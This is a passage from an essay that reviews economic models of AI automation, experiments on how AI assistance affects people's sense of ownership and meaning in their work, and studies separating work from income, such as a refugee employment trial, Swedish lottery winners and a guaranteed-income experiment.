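Their framework, which Gans summarises, treats work as a set of tasks. When machines take over tasks that people used to do, demand for workers falls, which they call the displacement effect. Two things can make up for it. Higher productivity makes products cheaper, so people buy more of them or have money left to spend on other things. Innovation also creates new tasks that people do better than machines, which they call the reinstatement effect. If productivity hardly rises, cheaper products add little demand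 for workers, and any recovery depends mostly on new tasks.

Suppose 1,000 call-centre workers earn $40,000 a year each, and their best alternative jobs pay $30,000. An AI system that does the work for $39,000 per worker would save the employers $1 million a year and cost the workers $10 million. Society would be $9 million poorer, because it would be spending $39,000 per worker to free people for work worth $30,000. If the system cost $15,000 per worker instead, the employers would save $25 million, enough to compensate the workers in full and have $15 million left.

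The cost rule goes wrong here because the call-centre wage is higher than what the workers can earn elsewhere. They may have a union, or their experience may be worth little in another trade. Keeping a worker in the job costs her employer $40,000 but costs society only $30,000, which is what she could earn elsewhere. If she also likes the job, society loses even more by automating it.

The bookkeeper's machine is a so-so technology too. At $45,000 it did harm, but at $20,000 it would have been worth buying even if it had destroyed all the meaning in her job. A firm that buys the machine suffers this kind of harm only if the price is in a fairly narrow range, above what she cost before the demonstration and below what she costs after it. If AI quickly gets much cheaper, its price won't stay in that range for long.

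In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell made a similar point about jobs in general. He thinks AI could put many people out of work without creating much wealth if it were "just a hair" cheaper than they are, but he expects technology that can automate so many jobs to make the economy grow very fast. Alex Imas, an economist interviewed with him, agrees that the case is hard to imagine, but worries that people will gradually move into worse jobs. The technology to replace telephone operators existed well before their jobs disappeared. The jobs took about twenty years to go, and many operators ended up in lower-paid work.

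Economists haven't settled how often automation leaves workers worse off overall. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) describes the evidence on employment and wages as ambiguous but reports wide agreement that people who do automatable tasks are at risk. Susskind thinks the profession has moved over about eighty years from "blinkered optimism" to "creeping pessimism", and that the pessimism now concerns the quality of work as well as the amount.

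### Work that isn't worth automating

All these models leave people with something else to do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if automation leaves them nothing else. He assumes that society develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, and that computing power, or compute, grows without limit. Compute is still finite at any given time, so using it for one thing means not using it for another.

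He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't grow indefinitely without bottleneck work, which he says likely includes producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without its price rising out of control. He suggests that this may include crafts, literature, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

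In the long run, machines do all kinds of bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise hold the economy back. People may work alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people, because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Suppose a novelist's books are worth $45,000 a year to her readers, and the compute needed to replace her could earn $60,000 in a fusion laboratory. Nobody will replace her while that is true. The cost rule applies here too, with the machine's cost set by what its compute could earn elsewhere.

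The novelist's safety has a cost, however, because her income can never rise above $60,000. If readers came to value her books more than that, someone would find it worthwhile to have an AI write them. The same limit applies to everyone, and it has a drastic effect on labour's share of the economy. If machines do some of every kind of work, Restrepo's equation for total output is:

*output = A × (Q + H)*

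In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income depends on how much compute there is relative to the amount needed to replicate all human work. When the two are equal, workers earn half of all income. When there is 99 times as much compute as that amount, they earn 1 percent, and their share approaches zero as compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Ten billion human brains together would perform about 10²⁸, even using the highest estimate he gives for a single brain.

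A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AI and go on producing what they used to produce. The argument assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. But a zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and demand from the machine economy might raise their prices. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Juelfs are less confident, and warn that wages could fall below what people need to survive if machines' advantage over people in turning energy and raw materials into goods keeps growing.

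Individual workers can lose income even if total wages don't fall. Restrepo finds that machines take over gradually if compute is the main constraint. If better algorithms are the constraint, a whole skill can suddenly stop being scarce, and the wage drops as soon as a machine can do the last task that only workers with that skill could do. Someone like Scripter's trucker would then lose income and a source of meaning at the same time.

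Press coverage made the model sound more reassuring than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that most work will survive because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, and if all work turned out to be a bottleneck, machines would do some of every kind of work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for deriving such striking predictions from a very general description of production. Because the description is so general, his results don't depend on one convenient formula, but the model also can't be used to identify which jobs are supplementary.

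Restrepo ends by discussing meaning. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed". In his own model, however, total wages measure what people add to output, and they are no lower than before, so if everyone stopped working, society would lose at least as much as it would today. It could easily absorb the loss, though, because nobody would go hungry and the economy would soon grow past its old level. The novelist's readers would still miss her books, while a farmer whose harvest was a negligible share of the total would have more reason to feel unneeded.

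### Buying from other people

In Restrepo's model, people keep some work because machines are more useful elsewhere. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, thinks people will keep much more work because customers want a person involved. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes any product that is worth more because a human was involved, from nursing and teaching to handmade suits. He gives the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

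Imas mainly argues that as AI makes most goods cheap and people get richer, they will spend more on what other people make or do. He compares this to farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Machines made food cheap, and because people could only eat so much, they spent the rest of their money on other things. Imas cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices. He expects spending to move toward human work partly because people want things that others can't have, and that desire is hard to satisfy. In his experiments, buyers paid more for exclusive art when a human had made it.

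Suppose a family spends $60,000 a year, with $50,000 going to things machines can make and $10,000 to services from people, such as tutors, cafés and concerts. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made things by 90%. In the future Imas describes, the family buys twice as many of them for $10,000 and spends the remaining $50,000 on services from people. But if AI also invents a drug that slows ageing and costs $40,000 a year, and the family buys it, only $10,000 is left for those services.

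In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that some goods are "human-intrinsic", so it doesn't follow that workers' share of income must collapse just because robots can do everything and outnumber us. But he told Patel that he expects spending on such goods to stay small, though it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian of the distant past predicting what people will buy when they are rich. She might expect them to tire of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending.

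This is a good reply to one of Imas's main pieces of evidence. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for categories such as restaurants, entertainment and education. That comparison shows what people do with more money when everyone can buy the same goods, but not what they will do once there are new ones. Imas answers that singers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector includes care and education and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. But many customers in that sector may mainly want a result. Parents who hire a maths tutor, for example, might switch to an AI if it improved their son's marks more. Imas admits that economists lack the data, and wants surveys of how much people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service.

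His account also allows labour's share of the economy to fall, as long as the relational sector stays substantial. He thinks his argument works best for rich countries and worries about poorer ones that make goods for export. Korinek and Juelfs call relational jobs "nostalgic" and say the jobs will last only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine is better, and have enough income to pay. If nearly all income comes from machines and a few people own them, everyone else will have little to spend on each other's services.

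Restrepo and Imas disagree most directly about the human touch. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for its absence. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, never got tired and was always available. He may be right about therapy, and he is surely right about treating sick children. It is much harder to see how more compute could replace a football match or a school play, where the audience has come to watch particular people. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that some work might also stay human because AI's training data contain no first-hand experience. In his model, wages for work that draws on such experience rise as AI gets cheaper. If some work can only come from people, and spending on it keeps pace with incomes, labour's share doesn't have to vanish.

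Even if Imas is right about jobs, people may not get to keep the activities they value. He describes a doctor whose other tasks have all been automated, but who still delivers the diagnosis and supports the patient because patients will pay for that. A doctor who chose medicine to comfort people might prefer this job to her old one, but one who loved working out what was wrong would lose that work to a machine, even though she still had a salary and grateful patients.

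## Experiments on people who make things with AI and people who receive them

The economic models can't measure how much it matters to a doctor if AI takes over the part of medicine she liked best, but experiments have begun to address questions like this. Researchers have asked people to make things with AI and measured how they felt about the result. They have also shown people the same picture or story under different labels to see whether they think less of it when they believe a machine made it.

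### Copying, approving and writing the first draft

In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) studied New Year's goals, which people usually write for themselves. They recruited 470 US adults online and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year. Some participants, chosen at random, then wrote three goals of their own. The others got three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and retyped them word for word. Two weeks later, 332 of the participants answered a second survey.

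| | Wrote their own goals | Got the AI's goals |
|---|---|---|
| How well formed the goals were (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feeling that the goals were theirs (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment to the goals (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Feeling that the goals reflected what they truly wanted (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence that they could achieve them (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Acted on at least two of the three within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

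The AI's goals were more specific, easier to measure and more clearly tied to a date. Another AI model scored the goals, and human raters agreed with it on a sample of 90. But people felt much less psychological ownership of the AI's goals, meaning the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. The gap was 1.38 standard deviations, and by the usual convention 0.8 is large. People also remembered their own goals better. Those who generally doubted their own abilities lost the most ownership, and Chi and colleagues think they are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

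The AI was at a disadvantage, though, because it had little more than a hundred words about each person's past year, written in response to questions that deliberately avoided goals. People who wrote their own goals could choose something they were already likely to do, such as running if they had just bought running shoes. Those given the AI's goals couldn't change or refuse them. A human stranger might have done just as badly, but the study didn't test goals written by one. It is good evidence that a well-worded goal isn't worth much if it is somebody else's, but weaker evidence that AI was the problem.

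Chi and colleagues also describe two studies in which AI helped people with their goals instead of writing the goals for them. In one, a chatbot helped people write better goals but didn't make them more committed to those goals. In the other, on career goals, people with an AI coach made more progress over two weeks than people with no help. They made no more progress than people who filled in a written questionnaire, so the benefit may have come from sitting down to think.

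A short story asks nothing more of its author once it is finished, so it is a fairer test of whether people enjoy the making. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. They randomly assigned the students to one of three ways of using it:

- The AI did everything from the first idea to the final edit. The student could approve or reject its work but not suggest anything.
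- The student came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI did the drafting and editing.
- The student and the AI worked together at every stage.

The three groups took about the same time, but the students who could only approve were the least satisfied. Their rating of how far the process let them do what they wanted fell from 5.10 out of 7 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, with no comparable fall in the other groups. They wrote about their stories with less pride, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story". Raters' scores for the quality of their stories also fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the group that worked with the AI throughout.

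These results are weaker than they look. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared the groups' changes in satisfaction from one day to the next, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The rule against suggestions also makes the experiment unlike ordinary chatbot use, since most people who dislike a plot will say so.

Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270. Copying AI text lowered people's sense of meaning and ownership, but writing a draft and then refining it with AI did not. This gives some support to the Hidden-Output Test's rule about first drafts. Someone who has written a draft has already made most of the choices that an AI could have made for them.

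### Control without ownership

If choices are what matter, people who steer an AI closely should feel that the result is theirs. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) found that this doesn't always happen. They gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation over food deliveries to a refugee camp, using 15 documents. One group had only the documents and a notepad. A second also had a chatbot. A third got a finished AI analysis, laid out in a framework that professional negotiators use. The fourth started with the same framework empty, and the AI filled it in as they asked questions.

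The groups with AI felt less ownership of their preparation than the group without it, by 0.42 standard deviations. People who built up the analysis through their own questions felt no more ownership than people who got it ready-made. Yet people can feel in control of the work without feeling that they are its author, since every group felt equally in control, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7.

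Less than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study finished it and qualified for the analysis, and the share who finished varied between groups, so the people left in each group may have differed. Even if the loss of ownership is real, it isn't obviously bad. Someone whose AI did a third of the analysis should say that it is less their own. The groups with AI also covered more of what a good negotiator would need to know, by 3.65 percentage points on average. For refugees waiting for food, that matters more than whether the negotiator feels ownership of the analysis. A loss of ownership matters more with a New Year's goal, because the person who sets the goal also has to carry it out.

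Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, looked at work that people had chosen to do. In three studies, they asked 651 regular AI users in the US and the UK to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. In the British study of 250 people, ratings of how authentic participants had felt averaged 6.21 out of 7 for the work they made alone and 4.97 for the work they made with AI. The gap was larger when they rated whether the work contained their love, at 5.60 against 3.92. They also felt more guilt, shame and disgust about the AI-assisted work, but the averages stayed below 2 out of 7, so few people can have been very upset.

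Carson and colleagues call these studies experiments, but they didn't assign anyone to use AI. People decide for themselves when to use it, and they may well use it for projects they care less about. Participants' answers hint at this, since they said they had been less motivated by things like self-expression and learning when they made the AI-assisted work. People usually have a reason for making something before they open a chatbot, so AI probably didn't cause all of that difference. In the British study, 59 of the works people made alone were crafts, hobbies or DIY, compared with 25 of the AI-assisted ones. A woman comparing a quilt she sewed for her daughter with a logo she made using AI would report less love for the logo even if she had drawn it herself.

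The researchers relied on memory because they doubted that an assigned task could stir feelings as deep as love, and they may be right. In the third study, they tried to change those feelings by asking some people to think about the parts of their own work they had felt passionate about, and others to think about the parts they hadn't. Neither love nor authenticity changed significantly, so it remains unproven that putting less love into a work makes it feel less authentic.

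### Going back to work alone

In four experiments with 3,562 people, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that AI raised people's performance while they were using it. But when they did the next task alone, they lost more motivation and became more bored than people who had worked alone throughout.

This doesn't show that using AI was unpleasant, since it may have been pleasant enough to make working without it seem dull by comparison. But it is a problem for the idea that people can always choose the hard way when they want to. A mathematician who uses AI from Monday to Thursday may no longer feel like proving anything by herself on Friday, even if she has lost none of her skill.

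Economists showed long before chatbots were common that people also work less hard when they think their work is pointless. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues (2008) and others, people did more work when they believed someone would use the results than when they expected the results to be thrown away. They sometimes also accepted lower pay for work they believed would be used, as the bookkeeper does.

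In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested whether a task can feel less meaningful just because AI did the step before it. In early 2025 they surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. Participants all rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water, but some were told that a marketing professional had written them and others that AI software had. They also rated how meaningful they found the task before and after, and at the end they could offer a slogan of their own.

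The effect on meaning was tiny. Ratings started at about 5 out of 7, and the AI label lowered them by an extra 0.09 points, or 0.07 standard deviations. This was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the data from both countries. The effect on effort was larger. About 26 percent of people offered a slogan, and the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly an eighth. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' own summary, says that the effects were similar in both countries. That is uncertain for effort, because the share fell by 4.4 percentage points in the Netherlands and only half a point in the US, though this difference could be due to chance.

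The fall in meaning is far smaller than the fictional one in the bookkeeper's story. But none of the participants had built a career on rating slogans about water, and a survey lasting a few minutes can't show what would happen to someone who had. The fall in effort is more convincing because it reflects what people did rather than what they said. They may have felt that their slogan wasn't needed, or just not enjoyed competing with software.

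### Workplaces where people felt better

Field experiments in companies have had much more positive results. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble who spent a day in 2024 working on real product problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Before and after the task, they asked people how enthusiastic, energetic and excited they felt, and how anxious, frustrated and distressed. People with AI reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones than people who worked alone without it.

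The participants had signed up to learn about generative AI, so a day without it may have been duller than they had hoped. The researchers first measured mood after assigning people to groups, which accounts for any disappointment people felt at the start but not for disappointment that grew during the day. Excitement also isn't the same as meaning or ownership, since people can have a lively day at work without feeling that they made anything.

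Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which 444 professionals did realistic writing tasks. Access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Nikolova and colleagues also cite research in Finland, where people who used AI more intensively were slightly more engaged in their work than others but no more satisfied with their jobs.

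An earlier study of customer support, described by Stanford University's business school, found a longer-lasting sign of satisfaction. Support agents with an AI assistant were less likely to quit than those without one. Brynjolfsson, one of the researchers, said they didn't know why, but guessed that the job is more enjoyable when customers like you and you can solve their problems faster. Quitting is a much better measure of satisfaction than a mood scale, because people have to give up a salary to quit.

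In a newer field experiment, a European technology services firm gave 316 employees in 42 teams an AI system that drew on its internal knowledge, according to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) reports that productivity and satisfaction rose, without saying by how much, and that colleagues sought out specialists more often than before. If so, AI can sometimes make people feel more needed. An engineer whose AI answers her routine questions may have more reason to go to the one person who understands the old billing system, but only as long as the AI doesn't understand it too.

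### Does it depend on which part the person keeps?

Most of these results could be explained if people are content when AI takes over the parts of a task they don't care about, and unhappy when it takes over the parts they do. The support agents still talked to customers, and the Procter & Gamble staff still decided what to propose. The students who could only approve, and the people who retyped goals, had nothing interesting left to do.

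People probably don't need to keep one particular stage of the work, provided they keep some real influence over the result. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped mainly by improving the ideas, and people's mood improved even though this was the part that the least satisfied students had lost. The difference may be that the staff could argue with the AI's ideas and add their own. Hosanagar and Ahn also found that students who worked with the AI throughout were about as proud of their stories as students who came up with the ideas on their own.

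Influence doesn't explain everything. In the slogan experiment, the task was the same whichever label participants saw, so they lost no part of it to AI, yet fewer offered a slogan under the AI label. The people preparing for the negotiation felt in control and still felt less ownership. Carson and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between how much of a work the AI had done and how inauthentic its creator felt. If the part a person keeps were all that mattered, someone who asked AI for a title should feel very different from someone who asked it for the whole poem. Some people may feel that any use of AI spoils a creative work, much as some climbers feel that bottled oxygen spoils a climb.

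Satisfaction therefore seems to hold up, and may even rise, as long as people can shape the work, but ownership tends to fall when AI contributes, even if they can. Joshi and Vogel (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written fiction when they had to write longer prompts, so effort can restore some of it. People will also differ over which part of the work they want to keep, and averages hide these differences. Carson and colleagues mention evidence that experts lose more ownership and agency than novices do, probably because AI replaces the skills they built their identities on.

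There is reason to be cautious about nearly all of these experiments. Most participants were students or paid online survey takers who spent minutes or hours on tasks they hadn't chosen. Apart from a few measures, such as quitting and offering a slogan, the results rely on self-reports. None of the experiments followed anyone for years while AI took over a craft they loved.

Some of the AI models are also long out of date. The students used ChatGPT 3.5 and called its stories flat and generic, so part of their unhappiness may have come from having to approve bad writing. Better models remove that complaint but leave less for a person to fix. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to last, because they think people will always want to exercise judgement. The goals experiment offers some support, since participants preferred their own goals even though GPT-5.2's were better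 formed.

### The same work under two labels

People often don't know when they receive AI-assisted work. Draxler and colleagues (2024) found that people who had AI write for them often didn't feel the text was theirs, but also didn't publicly say that AI had written it. To find out how much the origin of a work matters to an audience, researchers present the same work and vary only who they say made it.

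The result measures the human premium, the extra that people pay or the higher rating they give because they believe a person made or did something. Suppose people would pay $30 for a print if they thought an artist had made it and $24 if they thought AI had. The human premium is $6. An experiment with only these two labels can't show whether people are adding value for the artist or subtracting it for AI. That requires a third group that sees no label. If that group would pay $29, then $5 of the $6 is a penalty for AI, unless the group assumed that an artist had made the print.

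Nikolova and colleagues review several experiments of this kind. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed AI-generated paintings to two groups of about 150 people, who rated the paintings as more beautiful and worth more money when they were labelled as human-made. Millet and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments in the Netherlands and the UK, one on music with 206 people, two on paintings with 298 and 404, and one on art posters with 800. People felt less awe at work labelled as AI-made and were less willing to buy posters with that label, although no one actually paid for any.

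An experiment by Abel and Johnson (2025) did involve real money. They gave 654 Americans the opening of a short story by GPT-4, telling some that a human author had written it and others that ChatGPT had. Readers who were told it was by ChatGPT thought the story less authentic, less creative and worse as literature. But they read it for just as long as the other group and would pay just as much to find out how it ended. Among those who went on to earn the ending by typing out text, the ChatGPT group typed about 19 percent more words, though this comparison includes only people who wanted to continue.

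People who complain about AI art may still mean it, because a story's ending is a special case. Someone who has read half a mystery wants to know who did it, regardless of who wrote the story. A poster hangs on the wall for years, and its owner may have to tell visitors where it came from, which may help explain why Imas's art buyers did pay extra for human work. The premium probably varies a lot with what people are buying and why.

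The effect of an AI label can also be very small. In the water-slogan experiment, which had much larger and more representative samples than the art studies, the label lowered ratings of creativity and persuasiveness by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 3 percent. Trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan fell by 0.38 points, four times as much. People were suspicious of the AI, but they mostly judged the slogans by what they read. Judgments of love letters and wedding vows in the research by Claessens and colleagues were much harsher.

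### Without a label

People seem to dislike AI's work because they believe AI made it, rather than because it is visibly worse. Carson and colleagues cite four studies to show that people are generally not very good at telling AI's creative work from a human's. One of these, Porter and Machery (2024), found that readers couldn't reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of well-known poets, and rated ChatGPT's more favourably. AI also made the paintings and the story in the label experiments, and people liked them better when they thought a person was responsible.

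Professionals can prefer machine-assisted work too. At Procter & Gamble, expert evaluators rated proposals without knowing who had used AI. Proposals by people who worked alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than those by people who worked alone without it. Two-person teams without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who worked alone without it. For a company choosing a new product, this is a strong argument for using AI, regardless of how its staff feel about ownership of the work.

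But a reader who judges one work at a time can't see how much it resembles the others. Hosanagar and Ahn measured how similar stories were in meaning, using a standard scale on which identical texts score 1. Stories that students wrote without AI averaged 0.65. With AI, the average was 0.71 when students supplied the idea and outline, 0.74 when they worked with the AI throughout, and 0.78 when they could only approve. Stories in that last group each mixed more genres than the others, which might impress someone who read only one, but would probably be less impressive to a magazine editor who had two hundred of them. This is another externality, since a single writer has little reason to care that her story makes the whole collection duller.

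### Good reasons, prejudice and habit

Labeling something as AI-made doesn't change it, so a lower rating can look like plain prejudice, and sometimes it is. People who find a slogan less persuasive when they think software wrote it are probably making a mistake, because who wrote it doesn't change how many people it will send to the tap. The one innocent explanation is that someone who isn't sure whether a slogan is good, and who has seen many bad AI slogans, can reasonably treat its origin as evidence. That explanation gets weaker as AI improves, and it never applied to people who had the slogan in front of them and were competent to judge it.

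Other ratings aren't mistakes. If someone asks whether a poem is authentic, or whether a letter shows care, the answer depends on who wrote it and how. People also care about an object's history for reasons unrelated to its quality. Carson and colleagues describe research in which buyers will pay less for belongings that an admired person has handled if someone has sterilised them. They call this a kind of magical thinking, since people act as though something of the owner had rubbed off. But a man can prefer the jumper his grandmother knitted to a better one from a shop without believing in magic. He wants the one she made, and he would be right to feel cheated if he learned that she had bought it.

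The experiments often mix people's judgements of an object with their feelings about its origin. A single rating of a painting's quality may reflect its colours, admiration for the artist's skill, and resentment of the machine. Millet and colleagues found that the penalty for art labelled as AI-made was larger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Those people may value human creativity more, or AI art may threaten a belief they are fond of. A better experiment would ask separately about the object and its origin, and would include machine-made goods that nobody feels threatened by.

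Earlier psychology research had found that people value things more when they think somebody worked hard on them. Fuchs and colleagues (2015) found that people were more attracted to handmade products than to machine-made ones partly because they felt that the handmade products contained the maker's love. This held after accounting for effort, quality, uniqueness and price. In another study from the same year, people preferred handmade objects even when the handmade ones worked less well. The preference is strongest for things that express something about their owner, which may explain why an AI label lowers the value of a love letter much more than that of a slogan.

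This history makes it less likely that the human premium is just a reaction to a new technology. Factories have made cheap cloth for two centuries, and some people still pay extra for a handwoven scarf. Most people buy factory-made scarves, though, so the preference can last without supporting many weavers. The part of the premium that comes from suspicion of AI may fade sooner. Carson and colleagues point out that Americans and Britons are unusually sceptical of AI, and that people in countries such as China and Indonesia, who feel more positive about it, might react differently.

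## Studies that separate work from income

Most handweavers had to find something else to do once factories took over their trade, and it is hard to tell what they lost besides their wages. People who lose their jobs usually become unhappier, but they also become poorer, and unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. To find out how much the work itself mattered to people, researchers look for cases in which chance or an official rule changed people's work but not their income, or the other way round.

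### A job counting neighbours

The cleanest test comes from Bangladesh, where about 780,000 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar arrived in 2017. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 adults in three camps who hadn't worked in the previous two weeks. A random draw, made block by block, put them into three groups:

- 415 people got a part-time job for eight weeks, which paid about 450 taka ($5.30) a week.
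- 165 people got 450 taka a week just for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- 165 people got 50 taka a week for answering the same survey.

About three days a week, the workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what fifteen of their neighbours were doing, such as napping, praying or queueing for rations. The work took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told them that aid organisations needed the information to plan services. The pay was enough to at least double a refugee's normal weekly consumption.

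The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, of the job and the cash, each compared with the group that got 50 taka. Positive numbers are improvements.

| | Job | Cash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contact with other people | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Sense of control | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |

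On an index that combines all seven measures, the job raised wellbeing by 0.21 units. Cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily be chance. For comparison, refugees who had lost someone close to them in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who hadn't, a difference only slightly larger than the job's effect. The workers also reported fewer days of illness. They did better on tests of memory and arithmetic too, which can't be explained by people exaggerating their happiness to please an employer.

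When the eight weeks were over, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum. In the published version, Hussam and colleagues report that 66 percent were willing to work without pay. In the working paper, about 70 percent were, and 55 percent still preferred unpaid work when they could instead have had 200 taka for answering a short survey, about as much as the average refugee had in savings. Nearly everyone who said they wanted the extra week then did the work.

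It is less clear what they liked about the work. The workers spent the rest of their time much as the cash group did, and bought much the same things. Some of them got a calendar of their working days, to test whether a structured week was what helped, but it made no difference. A certificate to show future employers made no difference either. The clearest clue is that workers felt more valuable to their families than people in the cash group did, even though both groups brought home the same money. People may want the money to depend on something they did, which is close to wanting to be needed.

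### Men, women and a shortage of things to do

Men seem to have gained more from the job than women. Among men, the job raised the wellbeing index by 0.23 units and cash raised it by 0.05. Among women, the figures were 0.17 and 0.09, close enough that the job may have given them nothing beyond the money. Women thought themselves slightly more valuable to their families whether they got the job or the cash. Men who got the cash thought themselves slightly less valuable than men who got almost nothing, though that difference could be due to chance. The community expects men to be breadwinners, so getting money without working may remind them that they aren't.

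An earlier version of *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* said the benefits were concentrated among men. The later version calls the evidence for this suggestive, which is fairer, because the differences between men and women weren't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Women made up less than a third of the sample, and the researchers could recruit only those whose husbands agreed.

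Almost any job would also look good in a refugee camp. Bangladesh doesn't allow the refugees to take formal jobs, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal ones outside. Only 11 percent of the participants had worked in the previous month. They spent about eight hours of the waking day on what the researchers call leisure, which included naps and sitting idle. A retired radiologist with a pension can travel, join a choir or look after her grandchildren, so she has much less reason to count her neighbours without pay. The trial also admitted only people who were willing to work for two months, so it left out anyone who didn't want the work. The job was light, and the employer was kind.

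Boredom doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because refugees who had spent more of each day idle before the trial gained no more from the job than the others did. But even the busiest refugees had few of the free-time activities that people elsewhere have, so comparing refugees with each other can't show how a job compares with a full life outside work.

The trial could also understate what some jobs are worth. Eight weeks is too short for counting neighbours to become part of someone's identity, as trucking is for Scripter's trucker. The trial is therefore strong evidence that a job can be worth more than its pay, but much weaker evidence of how much more it is worth in a rich country.

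### Lottery winners who kept working

Studies of lottery winners can show what people actually do with a private income, rather than what they guess they would do. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues used records of about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. They compared people who had the same chance of a big prize but won different amounts, so the differences in their winnings were due to luck.

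A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced winners' work by an average of 1.3 hours a week, or 4 percent, and reduced the share of them with a job by about two percentage points. Their earnings stayed lower for more than ten years.

Most of the Swedish lottery winners still needed a wage. A million kronor was only about six years' disposable income for a typical Swede, and the average winner was 48, more than sixteen years from the usual retirement age. Their behaviour shows that people with a financial cushion don't rush to leave work, but it doesn't show that they would stay if they didn't need the pay at all.

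The winners were also no more likely than others to change their employer, occupation or industry. This counts slightly against Korinek and Juelfs's claim that richer people care more about the non-monetary side of work. If they do, some winners should have moved to more meaningful jobs with lower pay. Perhaps the winners already liked their jobs, or perhaps starting again at 48 is hard.

Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw, and found that large prizes had made people more satisfied with their lives and that the gain hadn't faded. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Similarly, the refugees who got cash became almost as satisfied with their lives as the workers did, but hardly any less depressed. Money may improve people's opinion of their lives more than it improves how they feel from day to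 day.

### A thousand dollars a month

A guaranteed income is closer to what many people propose for a world with little work than a lottery prize is. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that the research organisation OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois. A thousand people, chosen at random, got $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, while another 2,000 got $50 a month. All were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest incomes. The larger payment added about 40 percent to an average participant's household income.

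The recipients cut their work by about 1.3 hours a week. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. The largest share of the extra time went to leisure. Time diaries showed no real increase in childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

Individual choices varied widely around these averages. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes Nathan, who halved his 50-hour week so that he could take his four-year-old son fishing, fix cars with him and play Pokémon Go. Shawn, who had been working 72 hours a week, took a break and mostly played a game. Both probably made good use of the money, although an economist would have to classify Shawn's gaming as solitary leisure.

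The recipients didn't find better jobs. The researchers asked about many aspects of work, including wages, training and cancelled shifts, and could rule out even small improvements overall. Recipients who were looking for work were somewhat more likely to insist that it be interesting or meaningful, but the researchers asked so many questions that a difference of that size could have occurred by chance.

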